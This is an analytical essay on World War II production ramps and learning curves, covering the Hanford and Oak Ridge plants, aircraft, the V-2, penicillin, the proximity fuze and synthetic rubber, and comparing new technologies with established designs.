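The B Reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 26 September 1944. Early the next day, it ran for about three hours at a higher power than any previous reactor. Then its power began to fall, and by the evening of 28 September it had stopped. The next morning it started again, and its power climbed to the earlier level and fell again.

Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated DuPont's work with the Chicago scientists, plotted the readings, and their pattern suggested radioactive decay. The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* credits the physicist John Wheeler with the explanation. Splitting uranium produced radioactive iodine, which decayed into xenon, and the xenon absorbed the neutrons the reaction needed. When the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could start again. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, in Chicago, calculated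 that more fuel would overcome the effect.

The B Reactor had room for the extra fuel because DuPont had built many more fuel channels than the 1,500 Fermi reportedly thought were enough. The company did this over the objections of scientists who found it too cautious. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* credits the DuPont engineer George Graves with insisting on the spare space. Operators filled about 500 more channels, and the reactor ran.

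The spare channels, which Gosling calls fortuitous, were partly a precaution, because Wheeler had warned beforehand that elements like xenon might poison the reaction. In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, Bankoff (2004), writing as a participant, complains that well-known histories have neglected DuPont's engineers. The xenon episode supports this complaint, since the physicists found the cause within days but needed DuPont's spare channels to fix the problem.

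DuPont removed the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day, 88 days after the shutdown. Xenon probably caused much less delay than that, since the fuel needed weeks in the reactor anyway. Without the spare channels, DuPont would have had to run the reactor at much lower power or build a larger one. Workers could not have drilled new channels because the core was already radioactive. Building a replacement at the B Reactor's pace would have taken about another year. Hanford's two other wartime reactors had the same basic design, so they would probably have needed changes too.

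### What a pilot plant could reveal

X-10, an air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge with a small chemical separation plant, served as a partial pilot plant for Hanford. DuPont broke ground in February 1943, and the reactor started on 4 November. It ran with only half its channels filled and made plutonium by the end of the month.

X-10 was a poor trial for the Hanford reactors. In an interview in Voices of the Manhattan Project, Dale Babcock of DuPont explained that it would have been a reasonable pilot for helium-cooled reactors. But DuPont switched to water cooling in late February 1943, the month work began on X-10, and water cooling created very different problems. X-10's power was also far too low to reveal the xenon effect. The project had no time to build another pilot.

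The chemical plant at Oak Ridge was much more useful. To extract plutonium at Hanford, DuPont had to enlarge a laboratory process about a billionfold. The Oak Ridge plant showed that bismuth phosphate worked well for the main separation but not for concentrating the product. DuPont used lanthanum fluoride for concentration instead, and still had time to change the Hanford buildings.

Plutonium samples from X-10 also led to a change in the bomb's design, because they contained enough of an unwanted isotope to make the simplest design go off too early. In July 1944 Los Alamos dropped that design and turned to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. If Los Alamos had found the problem only when Hanford's plutonium arrived in February 1945, the plutonium bomb would almost certainly not have been ready that summer.

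Y-12 and K-25 had no full pilot plant, so their engineers found leaks, bad welds and electrical faults in the production equipment. S-50's builders, by contrast, copied a 100-column plant that the Navy was already building in Philadelphia.

### Building before the science was settled

The Manhattan Project overlapped development and production much more than the B-29 program, which began production before the plane's engine was reliable. Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant on 1 December 1942, the day before the Chicago reactor first worked. He also had the uranium plants, Y-12 and K-25, designed without knowing how much uranium a bomb would need. In July 1943 Los Alamos tripled its estimate, and Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12.

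Some of the early spending was wasted. The better barrier made much of the equipment for the earlier version at Decatur useless. Heavy-water plants cost about $27 million, but the wartime production reactors all used graphite instead to slow their neutrons. The larger write-off came after the war, when gaseous diffusion proved more efficient than Y-12. By the end of 1946 crews had dismantled all nine of Y-12's first-stage racetracks and six of its eight second-stage ones. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from the second-stage racetracks, however, so it would be unfair to call the plant a waste.

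In April 1944, with both Y-12 and K-25 in trouble, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Groves about the Navy's thermal diffusion work. The process needed huge amounts of steam, which the early power station built for K-25 could supply. Nuclear Museum's *S-50 Plant* dates Groves's approval of the plant to late June and says that 21 firms turned down the job of making the 2,142 columns to the required standard in 90 days.

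The National Park Service reports that the plant was built in 69 days. That period probably ended when the first racks were ready, because Gosling describes the plant as still only almost complete the following winter. Gosling also says the 90 days began on 27 September, but that date was more likely the deadline, since 90 days from late June would end then.

### Linking the plants in series

At first, Groves hoped that K-25 would make weapon-grade uranium on its own. In late summer 1943 he dropped the plant's most difficult upper stages and planned to send its partly enriched uranium to Y-12. This reduced what K-25 had to achieve, but made Y-12 essential.

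Even slightly enriched feed could raise a calutron's output, because the machine could process only so much uranium a day. If it recovered a fixed share of the uranium-235, raising the feed from the natural 0.71 per cent to 0.9 per cent would increase its output by about a quarter, and raising it to 1.1 per cent would increase it by more than half. S-50, which cost $16 million, could supply uranium of just under 0.9 per cent and so make the $478 million calutron plant noticeably more productive.

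Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, kept changing the uranium's route through the plants as each one improved. S-50 at first sent some of its output straight to Y-12. By April 1945, according to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*, K-25 was producing uranium enriched to 1.1 per cent uranium-235, so all of S-50's output went to K-25 and then to Y-12 for final enrichment.

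The project had started the parallel routes in case others failed, but combining the three unfinished plants produced the uranium bomb sooner than waiting for any one of them would have. It is hard to say how much sooner. Y-12 alone could have made enough enriched uranium, but more slowly. K-25 could not have done so in 1945 without its upper stages.

### If everything had been known on the first day

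Later plants give a rough idea of how long the work would have taken if nothing had needed inventing. Groves proposed a second gaseous diffusion plant, K-27, in the winter of 1944–45, and it was running by January 1946, about a year later. K-25 had taken 26 months from approval to first output. Not all of this difference came from having an established design, because K-27 was also much smaller and could use K-25's engineers, suppliers and power. A large new site took longer even when the process was familiar. The diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, started its first cells in 1954, two years after construction began, and was finished in 1956.

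Hanford's B Reactor also took no longer to build than later reactors at the site, whose physics DuPont's successors there already understood. The B Reactor took between 11 and 16 months, while H Reactor took about 19 months from March 1948 and C Reactor about 17 months from June 1951. The B Reactor's builders had less experience but worked with more urgency.

Complete knowledge would have helped Hanford most before construction and after start-up. With finished drawings, crews might have started two or three months sooner, although they would still have needed land, roads and a camp for tens of thousands of people. Avoiding the slug and xenon problems might have saved another one to three months. At Oak Ridge, Y-12 would have gained about four months from sound magnets and more from a second stage that worked at once. K-25 would have gained several months from having its barrier ready. Much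 of this time would have overlapped, so each route would probably have produced enough material for a bomb in about two years instead of 31 months.

Better knowledge would also have changed which plants the Army ordered. In 1942 Conant and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, decided that thermal diffusion would take too long to contribute much. Two years later, builders with a Navy design to copy and a power station nearby had the first racks of a thermal diffusion plant ready in about ten weeks.

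## Whether costs fell faster for new products than for established ones

Over any given year, the cost of a new product usually fell faster than the cost of an established one, mainly because a product that nobody had made before could double its cumulative output several times in a few months. Each doubling may also have reduced costs by more for new products, but the evidence for that is a handful of prices for penicillin and the V-2, compared with much fuller records for aircraft and ships.

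### Separating experience from everything else

In peacetime, falling costs and rising output can each cause the other. Experience lowers costs, but lower prices also attract buyers, which adds to cumulative output. Costs may also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as better machine tools. Lafond and colleagues therefore add a time trend to Wright's formula:

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

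Here t is time and a is the rate at which the cost would fall without any further experience. The economist William Nordhaus worked out what learning coefficient a researcher would measure if they left this trend out. If demand grows at a rate d for reasons other than price, and a 1 per cent cut in price raises sales by ε per cent, the measured coefficient is (a + bd) ÷ (aε + d). Suppose an industry has no learning, so b is zero, but costs fall by 5 per cent a year, demand grows by 10 per cent a year and ε is 1. The formula gives 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 0.33. The researcher would wrongly report a learning rate of about 20 per cent, the classic figure for aircraft.

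Wartime orders remove much of this problem. The Army bought bombers because it needed them, so ε was close to zero. Output also rose and then fell, which helps separate the effect of experience from the trend.

The test is less reliable for individual factories. Ilzetzki points out that officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest, and finds signs of this reverse causation in ordinary learning-curve estimates. Lafond and colleagues accept that the prospect of repeat orders weakens their case for individual firms.

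### What the three datasets show

The labour data are 152 monthly series of hours per unit. The product data come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives, and give an early and a late unit cost for 523 items. The contract data are ten price indices for the War Department and its branches. Lafond and colleagues used seven of these in their main estimate, leaving out the overlapping totals and the Quartermaster Corps, whose prices rose.

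| Data | Experience coefficient (b) | Learning rate | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Product costs | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.106 | 7% | 54% |

These figures come from the 2020 working paper. In the version published in 2022, Lafond and colleagues again conclude that experience and general progress mattered in roughly similar proportions. In *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) repeat the labour coefficient of 0.217 and the one-third share. They also describe the labour coefficient as four times the product coefficient, which is consistent with a product coefficient of 0.055. One of their checks on contract prices again gives 0.106.

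The labour result is the most reliable. It hardly changes when each series has its own time trend, whereas the effect of experience on contract prices disappears. Even in the main estimate, that effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Labour hours fell by an average of 6.6 per cent a month, compared with 0.8 per cent for both product costs and contract prices. The labour data are mostly for aircraft, which improved unusually quickly. New machinery can also reduce labour hours by a larger percentage than total cost.

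### Why the averages cannot settle the question

Lafond and colleagues asked whether demand lowers costs, and did not estimate separate rates for new and established products. Such a comparison would also be difficult with their data. Of the 152 labour series, 124 are for aircraft, 23 for Ford products and five for ships. The 523 products include 61 kinds of artillery and tank ammunition and 50 kinds of clothing, but only seven radar sets, and no penicillin or aviation fuel.

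The contract indices leave out government-owned plants run by contractors. Except for the Air Forces index, they also leave out the cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts that the government preferred for new products. Many of the least settled products are therefore missing. Most designs in the data were also fairly fixed, so the results may not apply to a weapon like the V-2, whose drawings kept changing.

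The correction for assumed prior experience causes a different problem in the product data. It credits every aircraft model and engine with earlier production equal to about a fifth of its wartime output. That makes sense for a bomber that reused familiar methods, but not for a really new engine, whose makers lacked such experience. With the correction, cumulative output of the P-61 night fighter doubled only 2.6 times during the war. Without it, the 680 aircraft built amount to 9.4 doublings. The correction therefore gives a much higher learning rate for the same fall in cost.

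The product data can credit a new aircraft with too much prior experience, but this criticism does not apply to radar. Lafond and colleagues set radar's prior experience at zero because they counted only 22 sets built anywhere before 1940. Their main labour estimates make no correction for prior experience, so they can understate it for an established aircraft. For example, Lockheed's B-17 plant at Burbank starts from zero, although Boeing had been building the bomber for years.

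In the indices, prices for the Signal Corps, which bought radios and radar, fell along roughly the same slope as those for most other branches. The Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other everyday goods, was the exception, perhaps because very familiar products had little room left for savings. The indices show no sign that newer equipment had an unusually steep learning curve.

### What lowered the hours for ships and bombers

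In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the falling labour hours on Liberty ships to production experience, and the ships became a standard example of learning by doing. In 2001 Peter Thompson added better data on the yards' equipment and found that capital investment explained most of the improvement. He also found that yards had gained some of their speed at the expense of quality, which led to cracked hulls. The fall in labour hours therefore overstates how much the yards learned.

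In 1945 Allan Searle found that rates of cost reduction varied more between shipyards than between types of vessel built in the same yard. If management caused much of that variation, a comparison of one new product with one established product may mostly reflect differences in how the two were managed.

Mishina reports that labour hours per aircraft at Boeing's Seattle plant rose 39 per cent, from 15,316 in August 1944 to 21,357 in December, while Boeing was cutting production of the B-17. This is another limit of the learning curve, since under Wright's formula hours per aircraft can only fall as cumulative output grows. Some of the earlier fall in hours had depended on running the plant at a high rate. But labour hours for Ford's M-20 armoured car kept falling after its output dropped.

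Pressure to produce more also raised productivity. To isolate this effect, Ilzetzki measured demand for a plant's aircraft by other plants' output of the same broad type, since military strategy decided whether the country needed more bombers or fighters. An extra 1 per cent of demand raised an average plant's productivity by about a third of 1 per cent. Over the following year, the gain was 60 to 100 per cent larger in plants that had been closer to full capacity early in the war. Managers under pressure changed their production methods, subcontracted work and reduced absenteeism. The cost of a new weapon might therefore fall quickly because its orders were urgent, and an established weapon with the same orders would benefit too.

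### Learning lost when a plant changes models

German aircraft makers also achieved very large savings with a fairly conventional product. In *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) studied the annual audits of seven firms, most of which worked on the twin-engined Ju 88 bomber. Average hours per aircraft at three of them fell from 100,000 in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941. By autumn 1943, Junkers needed only about 7,000.

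Germany built about 14,000 Ju 88s during the war. Even if firms had completed only ten by October 1939 and all 14,000 by the autumn of 1943, the learning rate would be about 22 per cent. The true rate was probably higher, because both assumptions overstate the number of times cumulative output doubled.

Small design changes did little lasting harm to productivity. When the firms switched to a new version of the Ju 88 in the spring of 1941, labour hours per aircraft rose for a few months, then returned to the earlier curve by June. Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg, which changed products three times, was the only one of the seven firms whose labour productivity kept declining. It went from building one bomber to making wings for the Ju 88 in 1940, then to building a different bomber in 1942 and assembling fighters about two years later. The arrival of large numbers of untrained concentration-camp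 prisoners in 1942 made that year's change harder.

In mid-1943 the aviation ministry told Henschel to prepare to build a Messerschmitt fighter, then withdrew the order when the preparations were almost finished. Henschel had to re-establish its Ju 88 line, and its productivity fell in 1944.

These losses were large because much of the learning was in the production system. Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year, so most of its progress cannot have come from individual workers' long practice. At Siebel, assembly lines and more interchangeable parts helped cut the number of workers needed for final assembly of a Ju 88 from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943. New workers could benefit from a better assembly line, but it was much less useful for building a different aircraft.

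The same loss appears in the totals for American industry. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) fell by 1.4 per cent a year. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* attributes the fall up to 1945 mainly to sudden changes in what factories made. A learning curve usually starts with a plant's first unit, so it leaves out the output lost while the plant was changing over.

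### The advantage of starting near zero

The appendix by Lafond and colleagues has enough production totals to show how much a low starting point mattered for real wartime products. The table uses the same 14 per cent learning rate for every product, so any difference in the last column comes from the starting point.

| Product | Made before the war | Made during the war | Doublings during the war | Cost fall at 14% per doubling |
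|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 4.89 million | 2.45 million | 0.6 | 8% |
| Warships | 889 | 733 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Aircraft | 62,401 | 296,429 | 2.5 | 32% |
| Tanks | 799 | 86,333 | 6.8 | 64% |
| Radar sets | 22 | 66,000 | 11.6 | 82% |

The prewar figures are rough. For example, the truck figure is a count of registrations, and the radar figure covers the whole world. Still, a truck maker would have needed a learning rate of about 95 per cent to match radar's fall in cost over the war, which is implausible for a mature product.

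Tanks relied on known technology, but they also gain a great deal in this calculation because American industry had previously made very few of them. An established design with little earlier production can therefore look like a new technology on a graph of costs over time.

### Prices for the V-2 and penicillin

The price usually quoted for a V-2 fell from 100,000 Reichsmarks in January 1944 to 50,000 in March 1945. Over that period the Mittelwerk's cumulative output rose from about 50 missiles to about 5,900, a factor of 118, or 6.9 doublings. The price therefore fell by about 10 per cent with each doubling (1 − 0.5^(1/6.9)), which is the learning rate. If all of the 250 to 505 missiles from Peenemünde count as earlier experience, there were fewer doublings and the learning rate rises to between 15 and 18 per cent.

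The two prices are round numbers and may not reflect what the missiles cost to make. The German aviation ministry drew learning curves for each aircraft producer to predict labour needs, then fixed prices in advance, partly on the basis of the savings it expected. If the army priced the V-2 in a similar way, the halving reflects what officials expected or could negotiate, and actual costs may have fallen faster or slower. Budraß and colleagues found a gap between expected and actual costs at Siebel, where labour costs for Ju 88 wings fell by about 25 per cent after officials apparently thought the learning was over.

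Forced labour lowered both the early and the late price of the V-2, because the Mittelwerk used prisoners from the beginning. It would change the learning rate only if the proportion of prisoners or the charge for their work changed. At Junkers the proportion of forced workers grew, and their lower pay probably made labour costs fall faster than labour hours. The price in both cases left out the harm to the workers.

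Penicillin's price fell much further, by 97 per cent on the commonly repeated figures of $20 a dose in July 1943 and 55 cents in 1946. Cumulative American output rose from about a billion units by mid-1943 to roughly 8,700 billion by the end of 1945, which is about 13 doublings. That gives a learning rate of 24 per cent, or perhaps 22 or 23 once some of 1946's output is included. The calculation assumes that the dose stayed the same size, and the early price may have included high profits or the cost of inefficient trial plants.

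The B-17 is useful for comparison because both its labour hours and its price are known. The next table uses two figures for each measure and covers only wartime production. For the B-17's labour hours, the second figure is the low reached in August 1944.

| Product | Measure | Doublings | Total fall | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 | Labour hours | About 10 | 89% | About 20% |
| B-17 | Price | About 10 | 40% | About 5% |
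| V-2 | Price | About 7 | 50% | About 10% |
| Penicillin | Price | About 13 | 97% | About 24% |

A learning rate calculated from only two points can be misleading. Mishina's estimate from 40 months of B-17 labour data was 27.9 per cent, well above the 20 per cent calculated here. The choice of measure matters even more, because the B-17's price fell only a quarter as fast per doubling of cumulative output as its labour hours. The V-2's price fell twice as fast as the B-17's price, but more slowly than the B-17's labour hours.

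Even that comparison somewhat favours the V-2, because the B-17 improved while its price fell, and American prices in general were rising by 5 to 10 per cent a year. A fairer benchmark may be the 523 products, whose costs fell by an average of 6.6 per cent per doubling when Lafond and colleagues left out the time trend. The V-2's 10 per cent is not far above this average, given the uncertainty about its price.

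Penicillin's 24 per cent fall in price per doubling is harder to dismiss. If the price had fallen by only 6.6 per cent per doubling, 13 doublings would have reduced it by about 59 per cent, to roughly $8 a dose. Replacing bottles with deep tanks and finding better moulds probably accounted for much of the further fall to 55 cents. Established products rarely had such a large change in production method still to come.

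Raytheon's switch from machined to stamped magnetron anodes was a similar change and may have cut costs sharply, but the size of the reduction cannot be calculated from its reported output without prices or labour hours. The two labour figures for the Jumo 004 are undated, so they cannot be matched to cumulative output. Penicillin is therefore the only one of these new products with reasonable evidence of unusually fast learning per doubling of cumulative output.

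## How the choice of dates and cases changes the comparison

Penicillin took 10 months to reach volume production counting from July 1943, and almost 16 years counting from Fleming's discovery in 1928. Any claim that new technologies ramped faster or slower than established ones depends on the choice of dates and projects.

### The cases side by side

The first five rows are established designs and the other nine are new technologies. The last two columns give the months to sustained volume.

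| Case | First demonstration | Production decision | First production unit | Sustained volume | Peak output | From demonstration | From decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Prewar models | Aug 1940 | — | Early 1942 | 1943 | — | About 18 |
| Ocean and Liberty ships | Prewar tramps | Dec 1940 | Oct 1941 | Jul 1942 | 1943 | — | 19 |
| B-17 | Jul 1935 | Jul 1940 | Sep 1941 | Jul 1942 | Mar 1944 | 84 | 24 |
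| B-24, Willow Run | Dec 1939 | Mar 1941 | By Jun 1942 | Mar 1944 | 1944 | 51 | 36 |
| B-29 | Sep 1942 | 1941 | Jul 1943 | Jul 1944 | 1944–45 | 22 | 35–42 |
| Magnetron | Feb 1940 | Apr 1940 | Aug 1940 | 1941 | 1944–45 | 11–22 | 9–20 |
| American microwave radar sets | Jan 1941 | Mid-1941 | — | Jun 1943 | — | 29 | 24 |
| Penicillin | May 1940 | Jul 1943 (or Dec 1941) | Mar 1944 | May 1944 | Jul 1945 | 48 | 10 (or 29) |
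| Jumo 004 | Oct 1940 | May 1943 | By Mar 1944 | Jul–Sep 1944 | Early 1945 | 45–47 | 14–16 |
| Welland | Apr 1937 | Feb 1940 | May 1944 | From May 1944 | After the war | 85 | 51 |
| V-2 | Oct 1942 | Dec 1942 | Dec 1943 | Sep 1944 | Jan 1945 | 23 | 21 |
| Fluid cracking | Aug 1940 | May 1940 | May 1942 | Aug 1942 | Aug 1945 | 24 | 27 |
| Uranium-235 | By Mar 1942 | Dec 1942 | By Feb 1944 | Jul 1945 | After Jul 1945 | 40 | 31 |
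| Plutonium | Dec 1942 | Dec 1942 | Feb 1945 | By Jul 1945 | After Jul 1945 | 31 | 31 |

The median is 24 months for both the new technologies and the established designs when counted from the production decision. Dating penicillin from December 1941 raises the median for the new technologies to 27 months. Also dating the V-2 from November 1938, when its first plant was ordered, raises it to 29 months.

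Counting from the first demonstration makes the new technologies look faster, with a median of 31 months against 51 for the three bombers. The choice of starting date changes individual cases much more than the medians. Penicillin has one of the shortest times from the decision, but the second-longest of the nine new technologies from the demonstration. The B-29 took about three years or more from the Army's order but only 22 months from its first flight, because the Army ordered it before it had flown.

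### Development before the decision

Counting from the original discovery or patent would make the new technologies look slow again. Whittle's jet, for example, took more than 14 years from his patent application. But the same rule would count the Liberty ship from the origin of its type of engine, in about 1880. Penicillin's 16 years also include most of a decade in which hardly anyone worked on it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Medicine's Manhattan Project* (1999), the Oxford team had shown by the summer of 1941 that the drug could cure people. Volume production followed a little under three years later.

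New products also drew on older development work. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) dates Pfizer's deep fermentation of citric acid to 1923, which would make some of the engineering behind its 1944 penicillin plant two decades old. A conventional aircraft could also take years to reach even its first flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *SB2A Buccaneer*, the US Navy ordered a prototype of Brewster's Buccaneer dive bomber in April 1939, and it flew in June 1941.

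Measuring from the decision date introduces its own bias, because officials choose when to decide. If they wait, the measured ramp is shorter even though nothing is delivered sooner. The German Air Ministry ordered the Jumo 004 into mass production ten months after the engine had flown in a fighter, while Groves ordered the plutonium plant a day before the first reactor worked.

### Growth from almost nothing

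Penicillin output grew 250-fold in the year to May 1944, doubling about every six weeks, but it started from almost nothing. By May, growth had slowed. Time reported that output that month was only a third higher than in April. At that rate it would double in 2.4 months, about as fast as B-17 output did in its first ten months.

Synthetic rubber had a similar pattern. The Polymer Science Learning Center gives American output of the main type as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. Output grew 49-fold in 1943, 3.7-fold in 1944 and by 13 per cent in 1945. Denain and Rivière use a multiple of 4.65 a year for wartime synthetic rubber, which is a reasonable average but doesn't fit any of these years well. They give the same warning about today's humanoid robots, whose output has been doubling every six months from a tiny base.

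Counting from when output reached a tenth of its peak removes much of this distortion. By that measure, the B-17 took roughly 23 months to reach its peak, penicillin about 15 months, the V-2 about 11 months, and aviation fuel about three years. The new products still look fast, but the V-2's peak was below its planned rate, and a lower peak is easier to reach.

### What counts as volume

The table uses different thresholds for volume production, such as about 170 magnetrons a month in one row and enough metal for a single bomb in another. If the magnetron's threshold were Raytheon's reported peak of more than 2,000 a day, its time from decision to volume would rise from 9–20 months to 45–64 months, making it one of the slowest cases instead of one of the fastest.

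Ending the ramp when output meets demand is equally awkward, because demand can grow in the meantime. Time reported in June 1944 that penicillin production was still far behind demand, because doctors were finding new uses faster than manufacturers could raise output. By that standard, penicillin had not yet reached volume production.

The time from the decision to the first production unit is easier to compare. The median was about 14 months for the established designs and 13 for the new technologies, or 19 with the earlier date for penicillin. Times for the new technologies ranged from 4 months for the magnetron to 51 for the Welland, a much larger spread than the difference between the two groups' medians.

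### New technologies that failed or came too late

All the new technologies in the table reached some kind of volume production, which is partly why they are famous. General Electric's first jet engine is not in the table because it never did. Several other projects had good scientists, money and official support but contributed little or nothing to wartime production.

During the war, chemists also tried to synthesize penicillin instead of making it by fermentation. In late 1943 the American government arranged contracts for this work with drug companies and two universities. Swann lists Merck, Pfizer, Squibb and Lilly among the firms, so some companies were working on both methods at once. Florey was still reporting progress towards a synthesis in mid-1944, but the molecule's structure was very hard to determine, and chemists did not complete a practical synthesis until 1957. A planner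 who had chosen synthesis over deep-tank fermentation in 1943 would have had no penicillin for the war.

The gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier isotope moves outwards, was an early American favourite for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* gives an early estimate of 6,000 machines for a plant making 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. By autumn 1942 the test machine was separating only 60 per cent as much as theory predicted, and the estimate had risen to as many as 25,000. Westinghouse expected to make 1,000 a month, starting six months after an order. If the Army had ordered 25,000 in November 1942, the last would have arrived in June 1945 at that rate, leaving almost no time for the full plant to run before the war ended.

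The project instead chose gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic method that November, and Groves ended the centrifuge work in January 1944. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* reports that by then engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and pilot units were enriching uranium almost as well as theory predicted. The centrifuge later became the most efficient method, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Jesse Beams*, so it was a failure only when judged by the war's timetable.

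Two jet engines also came too late. Hans von Ohain's team at Heinkel had powered the world's first jet flight in August 1939, but its later engine, the HeS 011, never went into production despite considerable effort. Budrass reports that Heinkel set up a company of 295 people for Ohain's work in 1941 and then bought an engine maker with about 1,800 employees to manufacture the engine.

Lockheed proposed its L-1000 to the US Army in March 1942. McCutcheon (2022), in *The Lockheed L-1000 (XJ37) Turbojet*, describes an engine with coolers between its compressor stages, a variable-speed drive and an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. The head of the Army's engine laboratory objected that each of these could be a separate research project. Lockheed later simplified the design, but in June 1943 it still estimated that doing the phases one after another would take 53 months. The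 Army ordered an engine for delivery in August 1945, and the first was about two thirds complete when the war ended. Franz had avoided taking on so much research with the Jumo by choosing easier parts and a modest target.

Germany's nuclear programme made even less progress. In 1942 the army concluded that the programme would not produce a weapon in time and gave up control of it. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, so there was no production ramp to measure.

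### Failures with established designs

The comparison also needs failures among established designs, because Liberty ships and B-17s are famous successes too. Brewster, for example, began producing the Buccaneer before it had flown, with orders for 750 from Britain and 162 from the Dutch. The aircraft was overweight and underpowered, and it never saw combat, serving instead as a trainer and target tug.

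Brewster also built the Corsair, a good naval fighter that two other companies were making successfully. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Historic Aircrafts Lackluster Performance Part II* (2017) reports that several of Brewster's Corsairs lost their wings because of poor fittings. The company made 735, none of which reached a front-line unit, and the Navy cancelled the contract on 1 July 1944. Brewster failed with a proven design, as Higgins did with the C-46 transport.

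Familiar technology could also fail when designers pushed it too far. Germany's Heinkel 177 bomber used joined pairs of piston engines, each pair driving one propeller, and the engines were notorious for catching fire. Budrass also describes two very powerful British piston engines, the Rolls-Royce Vulture and the Napier Sabre, as troubled.

These examples can't give a failure rate for either group, because nobody has a complete list of the projects governments started. The new technologies mostly failed before production, while Brewster failed after delivering hundreds of aircraft. In most of these cases, another supplier or method replaced the one that failed. The Navy got its Corsairs from other factories, and the Manhattan Project enriched its uranium by methods other than centrifuges.

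### Two further cases

The proximity fuze and American synthetic rubber are useful checks because they played no part in the medians above.

| Milestone | Proximity fuze | Synthetic rubber |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | January 1942, firing test | 1929, Buna S in Germany |
| Production decision | January 1942, pilot production; August 1942, mass production | May 1941, 40,000 tons a year; January 1942, 400,000 tons a year |
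| First production unit | By November 1942, 5,000 in store | May 1942 |
| First sustained volume | 1943, about 160,000 a month | April–June 1944, output meets demand |
| Peak output | 1944–45, at least 40,000 a day | 1945, 756,042 tons |

#### The proximity fuze

Gunners had to set an ordinary anti-aircraft fuze to go off when they expected the shell to reach its target. The proximity fuze contained a tiny radio that sent out waves and detected their reflection from the aircraft. It set off the shell when the combined signal from the outgoing and reflected waves grew strong enough. The parts had to survive an acceleration 20,000 times that of gravity and fit into a space the size of a pint milk bottle.

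Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, dates the start of the main American proximity fuze project to August 1940. On 29 January 1942, 52 per cent of the fuzes in a test worked, and the Navy ordered pilot production at once. Engineers were still replacing the battery, because dry cells broke under the shock of firing and did not keep well aboard ship. In the new version, the shock activated the battery by breaking a glass capsule of liquid. In August 1942 the cruiser Cleveland, with Howeth aboard, destroyed all three target drones with four shells. Mass production followed, and a shell with the fuze first shot down an enemy aircraft on 5 January 1943.

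The fuze reached volume production 12 to 23 months after the order for pilot production, or 5 to 16 months after mass production started. That is about as fast as the magnetron, another small device that engineers could test and change quickly. The Navy wrote loose specifications so that manufacturers could include later improvements, and had samples flown across the country every day for testing. Allard, in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, also credits the laboratory's control of everything from research to pilot production and quality checks.

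The price of a fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945, while total output reached 22 million. If the first price applied to the first 5,000 fuzes, cumulative output doubled about 12 times and the learning rate was about 26 per cent, close to penicillin's. The true rate could be quite different, because the early price may include the cost of setting up production. The later price must come from near the end of the war, because at $18 each, the $450 million of contracts in 1945 would have bought 25 million fuzes, more than the whole wartime total.

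#### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off almost all of America's natural rubber. The main synthetic substitute, which the Germans called Buna S, was made from styrene and butadiene. Germany was already making it in quantity, so the rubber itself was an established product. American firms already made styrene commercially but not butadiene, and the new part of the American programme was making butadiene from petroleum on a large scale.

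Officials caused much of the early delay. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, blames Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending and doubted that the country needed so much synthetic rubber. The basic plan was ready in November 1940, but work had not begun on any butadiene plant by Pearl Harbor. American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* reports that Frank Howard of Standard Oil warned in 1941 that large-scale production would take 24 to 30 months, while Jones's agency expected 18. Output caught up with demand 27 to 29 months after the large programme began in January 1942, which was within Howard's range.

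Some plants made butadiene from alcohol, a simpler method that the Soviet Union already used. The programme therefore allows a comparison between a known process and a new one for making the same chemical in the same emergency. Field gives each plant's opening month, rated capacity and output. The table totals the capacity and output figures up to June 1944, counting each plant's opening month as a full month.

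| Source of butadiene | Rated output, long tons | Actual output, long tons | Actual as share of rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, three plants | 248,000 | 321,000 | 129% |
| Petroleum, four plants | 109,000 | 65,000 | 59% |

The alcohol plants also opened sooner on average. At Institute, West Virginia, the first butadiene unit was running in January 1943, less than ten months after work began, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. The three largest petroleum plants did not open until 1944, partly because their process was new, but also because they needed more steel and equipment and competed with aviation fuel for both. Two of the four had also been open for five months or less. The petroleum process was still the better long-term choice on cost, since by 1945 its butadiene cost 10.5 cents a pound, compared with 41 cents from alcohol.

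Unlike the fuze makers, rubber managers avoided design changes. In September 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, which Roosevelt had appointed to review the programme, recommended no further substitutions in the existing plans. Rubber plants took a year or more to build, so a freeze made sense, whereas fuze makers could change the design in their next batch.

### What holds whichever dates and cases are used

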